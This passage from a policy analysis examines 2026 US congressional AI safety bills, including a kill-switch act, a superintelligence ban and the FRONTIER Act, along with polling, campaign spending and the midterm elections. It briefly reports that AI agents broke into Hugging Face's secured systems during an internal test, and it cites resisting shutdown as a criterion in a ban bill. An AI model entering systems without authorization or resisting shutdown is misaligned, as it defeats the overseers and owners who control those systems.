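The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It would cover any system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million the year before. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

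The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, but the attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill may also conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would make the commerce secretary's order the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would probably have to change one of the bills before passing both.

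In the Senate, Cruz, Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune have been revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that drafts would make companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models cause. Cruz is involved even though he tried to stop states from regulating AI a year earlier. Thune could bring the bill to the floor himself, which most of the other sponsors could not do, but he will lose that power when Democrats take over the Senate.

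Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency could protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission and resisting shutdown, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI's agents entered secured systems in July, so the ban could cover existing models unless the bill requires a system to meet several criteria at once.

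Khanna, who had opposed California's stricter bill in 2024, cosponsored the ban. He and the lead sponsors all caucus with the Democrats. Some narrower bills also began with sponsors from only one party. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes an AI risk bill from three Democratic senators, led by Mark Warner of Virginia.

### The House caucus

On November 19 Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to endorse legislation and to have developers, experts and officials brief members after an AI incident. Like other caucuses, it can't amend bills or send them to the floor.

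*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 21 Democrats and eight Republicans as members, including the three chairs. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) found the Republican membership notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. But the eight make up less than 4% of House Republicans, and three of them come from Utah, where Fiefia's bill had already attracted Republican support.

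Members of the caucus agree more about the danger than about what to do about it. Casar and Khanna want to ban superintelligence, Obernolte wants uniform federal rules, and Lieu wants states to keep the power to go further.

### How far each kind of bill has gone

The FRONTIER Act easily met Harbridge's 20% test for bipartisan cosponsorship when Obernolte introduced it, with three Democrats among its five cosponsors. A bill to protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copies also meets the test, with a Democratic sponsor and six Republicans among its 11 cosponsors. But cosponsoring a bill requires little of members, and progress has varied widely between bills on different subjects.

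| Kind of bill | Example | Who would bear most of the burden | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms and people who publish the images | Law, May 2025 |
| Lawsuits over sexual fakes | DEFIANCE Act | People who make the images | Passed the Senate, January 2026 |
| Data centers' power costs | Ratepayer Protection Act | Large data centers, if states adopt the rules | Passed the House, September 2026 |
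| Children and chatbots | GUARD Act | Chatbot companies | Approved by a Senate committee, April 2026 |
| Research and standards | Parts of the June draft | Mostly the government | Approved by a House committee, July 2026 |
| Safety duties | FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Sent to House committees, July 2026 |
| Power to shut down AI | AI Kill Switch Act | Frontier developers | Sent to a House committee, July 2026 |
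| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar's bill | Frontier developers | Introduced, September 2026 |

Bills that regulate frontier developers have made the least progress. This fits the history of cybersecurity, where Congress protected companies that shared information but refused to set security standards for them. The GUARD Act is an exception, since it would put heavy duties on chatbot companies and still passed committee unanimously. It is meant to protect children, which may make senators more willing to impose those duties.

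Timing explains part of the difference. The TAKE IT DOWN Act dates from 2024, while the leading frontier bills arrived in the second half of 2026, shortly before the House left for the midterm elections. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package. A bill that has been in committee for little more than four months may just need more time.

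Even an overwhelming vote in one chamber doesn't guarantee a law. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417–3, so the parties' levels of support differed by at most about 2 percentage points. The bill would only require state regulators to consider making large data centers pay for the power-grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it on a 57–43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

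At a panel in Washington on December 1, Fiefia said he wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler didn't expect one in that time. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that made the $600 billion estimate, expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that all three wanted more oversight of AI. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, while Schruers wanted a consistent standard for companies in all 50 states.

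## Whether the conditions behind these cases hold for AI

The leading AI safety bills of 2026 had sponsors from both parties, but none had become law by early December. Several conditions seem to have helped the parties act together in the earlier cases. Depending on the case, industry could accept the remedy, people agreed on how to measure the harm, neither party would abandon the victims, or the task could be finished. Sometimes there was a foreign adversary, the organized interests cut across party lines, or no party leader was closely identified with the issue. AI meets some of these conditions better than others, and the 2026 election campaign weakened at least two of them.

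### What Democrats and Republicans tell pollsters

Pollsters word their questions about AI in many ways, so only a repeated question can show whether the parties are moving apart. Since 2021 Pew has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the shares who are more concerned:

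| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | 14 points |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | 13 points |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | 9 points |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7 points |

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) described a near-tie between the parties that lasted a year at most. By 2026, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, by half the margin Republicans had held in 2021. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties barely changed. This pattern is consistent with early partisan sorting. Democrats also became more likely than Republicans to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, by 75% to 68%, whereas two years earlier Republicans had led by 70% to 58%.

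Pew's latest survey dates from June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before President Trump called the danger a hoax. In a poll that ended on June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans told AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and a research center, that it was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two pollsters used different wording and samples, so the wider gap in September isn't evidence that Trump changed anyone's mind.

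Comparing questions within one survey is safer than comparing them across surveys. The table below uses the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) and the party figures in the center's results tables (2026). The Fox News results come from Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), and the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos results come from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

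| Poll in 2026 | View | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | AI's effect on the country will be negative | 45% | 38% | 7 points |
| | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Fox News, May | Protecting the public should come before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| | The US should coordinate with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 points |
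| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 points |
| | High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 points |
| | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 points |

In the first two polls, voters agreed more on the hazard, or on a general aim, than on what the government should do. Answers to the question about regulation also reflect party loyalty, because a Republican who answers "too little" is criticizing a government run by Republicans, but more than half of Republicans still gave that answer.

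Party loyalty probably affects trust as well. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. A Democratic president might reverse the gap in trust in the United States, but the gap over the European Union probably reflects an older disagreement about international institutions.

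Voters in both parties distrust large technology companies. In a December 2025 poll, 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans said they had too much influence over AI policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes federal limits on state AI laws, sponsored the poll, which is a reason for some caution about the results.

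### A remedy the industry could accept

DuPont accepted limits on CFCs partly because it could sell the substitutes and partly because a treaty would bind its European competitors. AI companies could probably afford the cheaper remedies in the current bills, such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Some executives have asked for more. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed calls for greater caution, according to EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail*.

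DuPont had a new refrigerant to sell, but a slowdown in AI gives companies no comparable product. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, so it has reason to accept a limit only if they must obey it too. A federal law could bind American developers, but binding Chinese developers would take an international agreement.

The comparison with ozone is less encouraging because the parties' voters take opposite sides on international coordination. Pausing advanced development, the expensive remedy, does have public support. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause until Congress passes rules, and 32% wanted them to continue, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

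### Measuring the harm and finding the victims

The risk that people lose control of a powerful AI system has no measure comparable to skin cancer deaths or tons of sulfur dioxide. AI also causes harms that people can observe, and the parties are closer on those. In the October ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 65%, again with majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Extinction was still a matter of argument at the time, but AI agents had already broken into Hugging Face.

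The lack of an agreed measure makes legislation harder but does not rule it out. Congress acted on acid rain when, by some estimates, the benefits were no higher than the costs, and on genetic discrimination when almost no cases had reached the courts. Mandatory incident reports would at least give both parties the same list of events to debate.

AI has victims whom both parties want to protect. The law on intimate images and the unanimous committee vote on AI companions for children both relied on young victims. Workers are a larger group, and about eight in ten Americans, including most people in each party, told AP-NORC that the government should make protecting them a high priority.

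Politicians who sympathize with workers haven't agreed on how to help them. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat, has proposed a fund for retraining and other support, financed by changing how data centers account for depreciation. Crowell & Moring report that he also worked with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, on a commission to identify what Congress could do for workers. A commission lets the parties postpone their older dispute over taxes and spending, but it doesn't help people who have lost their jobs.

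### A task with no end date

Unlike the Year 2000 repairs, AI safety work has no deadline or end point, because each new model may do things that earlier ones couldn't. A legal threshold based on computing power may soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones. An agency will have to be permanent to keep up with new models, which gives conservatives who accepted a temporary Year 2000 council a reason to object.

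Laws on narrower parts of the problem, such as removing intimate images or capping the electricity a data center uses, have passed more easily than laws imposing general duties on developers.

### China as an argument for and against rules

In the March 2025 Pew survey, 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted China's ability to regulate AI properly. This shared distrust has helped the bills on chip exports.

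Competition with China is a better basis for cross-party agreement on exports than on domestic safety rules such as testing. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to consider that competition highly important, according to AP-NORC, and Trump uses it to reject new safeguards. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote on September 14. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly fewer than half of adults rated competition with China as highly important, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

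### AI money in both parties

Two networks of campaign groups backed by AI companies or their executives and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's main committee had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The two networks reflect a disagreement between OpenAI, which wants only the federal government to regulate AI, and Anthropic, which supports stronger state laws, as the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) explains.

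Both networks helped candidates of both parties. Leading the Future has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic one, Think Big. The candidates Public First helped included Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on AI and nuclear risks, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs the House Democratic commission on AI.

In Florida's 25th district, industry money went to the Democrat, contrary to the usual expectation. Think Big spent $310,000 to help Jared Moskowitz in his Democratic primary. Defending Our Values, a group that wants stricter safety rules, spent nearly $857,000 to support the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won the general election.

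The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Think Big spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and a group backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, 39% to 35%. CNBC calculated that about three-quarters of the AI groups' spending on federal candidates went to primaries. In a primary, a group can influence a party's position on AI without helping the other party.

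NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and at least 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future's record looks better partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It also spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, but he then came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

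In Jochim's account, parties have less reason to fight when each would lose some allies by taking a side. The two networks partly create that situation, but other donations are more partisan. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns. Those totals probably include donations to the network.

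Leading the Future also lost its only named Democratic funder, Ron Conway, who distanced himself from it in October. On the other side, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, several Republicans whom Public First supported through an affiliated committee lost, while the Democrats it supported did better. If both trends continue, the industry's opponents in Congress will mostly be Democrats and its donors will mostly favor Republicans.

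### Trump, his critics and the White House accord

In mid-September, prominent leaders of both parties took positions on AI within days of each other. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as Trump's third attack on safety regulation in three days. Trump also argued that the government already has extensive power to act against companies, so he was rejecting new rules, not all government involvement.

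On the same day, Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, called for a responsible slowdown, a federal oversight body and an international agreement that includes China. The week before, Barack Obama had urged Democrats to develop a clear plan for AI. Republican voters who follow the news have therefore heard their president dismiss the danger and two leading Democrats take it seriously. In Merkley and Stecula's climate experiment, a Democratic endorsement of the science was enough to increase Republicans' doubts.

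The cues on AI are less consistent than that, because some of the loudest warnings come from the people who build the systems. Trump also complicated his message. On September 29, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). He called it a "constitution," The Pulse of NH reports. His decision to sign it suggests he thinks there is something to control.

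Congress could later turn the accord's promise of an outside auditor into a legal duty, and companies that had signed would find it awkward to object. But Republicans could also point to the accord as proof that no law is needed.

Trump is closely identified with one side of the AI issue, but some Republicans already disagree with him in public. Donalds supports state rules, and Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have spent years on bills to restrain technology companies. In an AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

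### The midterms and the data-center votes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. They also gained six governorships to reach 30, Lau and colleagues report. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% a major factor. Accounts of the poll differ on whether the question named AI as well as data centers. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good.

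Democrats used the issue in several prominent races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" in an ad and beat him 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the center of AI development, then announced a halt to new data-center permits as opposition grew. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants a moratorium on data-center construction.

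These races don't show that data centers decided the election. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, with voters unhappy about the economy and the cost of living. Voters in an exit poll can also call as many issues as they like a "major factor," so that answer doesn't show which issue mattered most to them.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) tried to isolate the backlash's effect on voting with an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among opponents of local data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition still correlated with Democratic support after adjustment for party, ideology and demographics. This is better evidence than an exit poll, but people who were already turning against Trump may have turned against data centers because he defended them. A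 stronger test would compare places where a developer had announced a project with similar places where none had.

Ballot measures are better evidence of agreement, because voters decide on a policy without a candidate or party attached. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on November 3 and favored new limits in 40 of them. For the whole year, Ballotpedia found that voters favored limits in 46 of 47 measures, according to Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

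About half of the measures were in Ohio, which Trump carried in the last three presidential elections. Trenton banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, with 80% in favor, and Perry approved restrictions with 87%, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Majorities that large in such a state almost certainly include many Republicans. But opponents in these places had already organized to get a measure on the ballot, so other towns might vote differently.

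The remedies were also fairly narrow. Many applied only to very large facilities or lasted only a short time, such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have permits. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce argues that communities with restrictions will lose jobs and tax revenue, but for many residents that loss is less certain than a higher electricity bill.

### Whether data centers could make AI safety partisan

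Anger at data centers could make AI safety a partisan issue, because some candidates campaign on both. William Lawrence, a Democrat elected to the House from Michigan, opposed local data centers and called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's Democratic senator-elect, spoke out against data centers and wants to ban superintelligent AI. If voters mostly hear about a pause from candidates who also attack Republicans over electricity bills, they may come to see both a pause and opposition to data centers as Democratic causes.

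Voters' views of AI and data centers are already linked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose data centers in their community, while those who expect it to help are more open to them. Data centers also connect AI to the environment, an issue that has divided the parties for decades. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that limiting AI's environmental harm is highly important. O'Brian argues that such links to older views can determine which party adopts a new issue.

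AI legislation may also have lost some Republican partners because of the campaign. Husted, whom Brown attacked over data centers, was the Republican sponsor of a bill to protect children from companion chatbots. The bill's Democratic sponsor will need another Republican partner in January.

But most objections to data centers have little to do with dangerous AI. Of the people asked in the August survey to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Congress could satisfy many of these voters by making data centers pay for their own power, without regulating frontier developers.

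Data centers have so far produced more agreement in Congress than frontier safety has. On November 9 the Senate voted 73–25 to take up a bill from Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and others that would protect electricity customers from data centers' costs. With 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats in the Senate, at least 26 Republicans and 20 Democrats must have voted yes. The danger of AI safety losing cross-party support comes mostly from campaigns, where a candidate gains more by blaming the other party than by sharing credit with it.

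### The case that AI will divide the parties

The politics of AI now resemble the early politics of climate change. The partisan gap in concern has reversed since 2021 because liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans changed their views. A Republican president has called the hazard itself a hoax. Democrats believe that attacking the industry helped them win, and they will control the committees that investigate it. Republicans may respond by defending Trump's policies.

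Jochim's estimate points the same way. In her data, public attention brings the parties together only when voters clearly trust one of them more on an issue. On AI they don't. In April 2026, voters thought Democrats would handle AI better by 51% to 46%, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. In September a New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal (2026). With a reputation gap of 5 points, her equation gives

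**change in party gap for each extra point of attention = 0.41 − 0.03 × 5 = 0.26**

If another 10% of Americans came to see AI as the country's most important problem, the party gap in House votes would widen by about 2.6 points. The effect is small and the estimate is rough, but it gives no reason to expect more public attention to narrow the gap.

However, AI has not become very partisan so far. The 7-point gap between the parties in Pew's 2026 survey is much smaller than the 49-point gap in worry about climate change in 2017, although the questions differ. Annenberg asked whether Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and 22% of each party thought the two would have done about the same. There is also no proof yet that Trump's words have moved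 Republican opinion, and President Biden's support for nuclear power did not turn Republicans against it. Pew's next survey will be a better guide than any poll so far, because it can repeat its question after the events of the summer and autumn.

### The case that AI will stay bipartisan

Republican politicians who follow Trump on AI may end up disagreeing with their own voters. More than three-quarters of Republicans in the Fox News poll put protecting the public ahead of innovation, and most Republicans in Annenberg's survey wanted more regulation. Abbott and Donalds moved toward those voters without waiting for Trump. So did Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, who changed his position on data centers before losing his Senate race. AI companies disagree about regulation and fund candidates in both parties, so neither party can easily become the party of the whole industry. Matt Levendusky,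 a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks either party could benefit by persuading the public that it has the right approach.

This argument depends on Republican voters punishing politicians who ignore them, and the exit polls cast doubt on that. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Politicians have little reason to defy the president over a concern that doesn't change votes. Competing for the same voters can also lead each party to write its own bill and oppose the other's, as both did on cap and trade.

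The Republicans with the most reason to cooperate are probably those from closely divided states and districts, who could lose their seats if a few voters abandoned them over AI. Democrats will still need four Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." His network can therefore block regulation by keeping a few dozen senators opposed, while supporters of regulation have to hold together a coalition that includes both parties.
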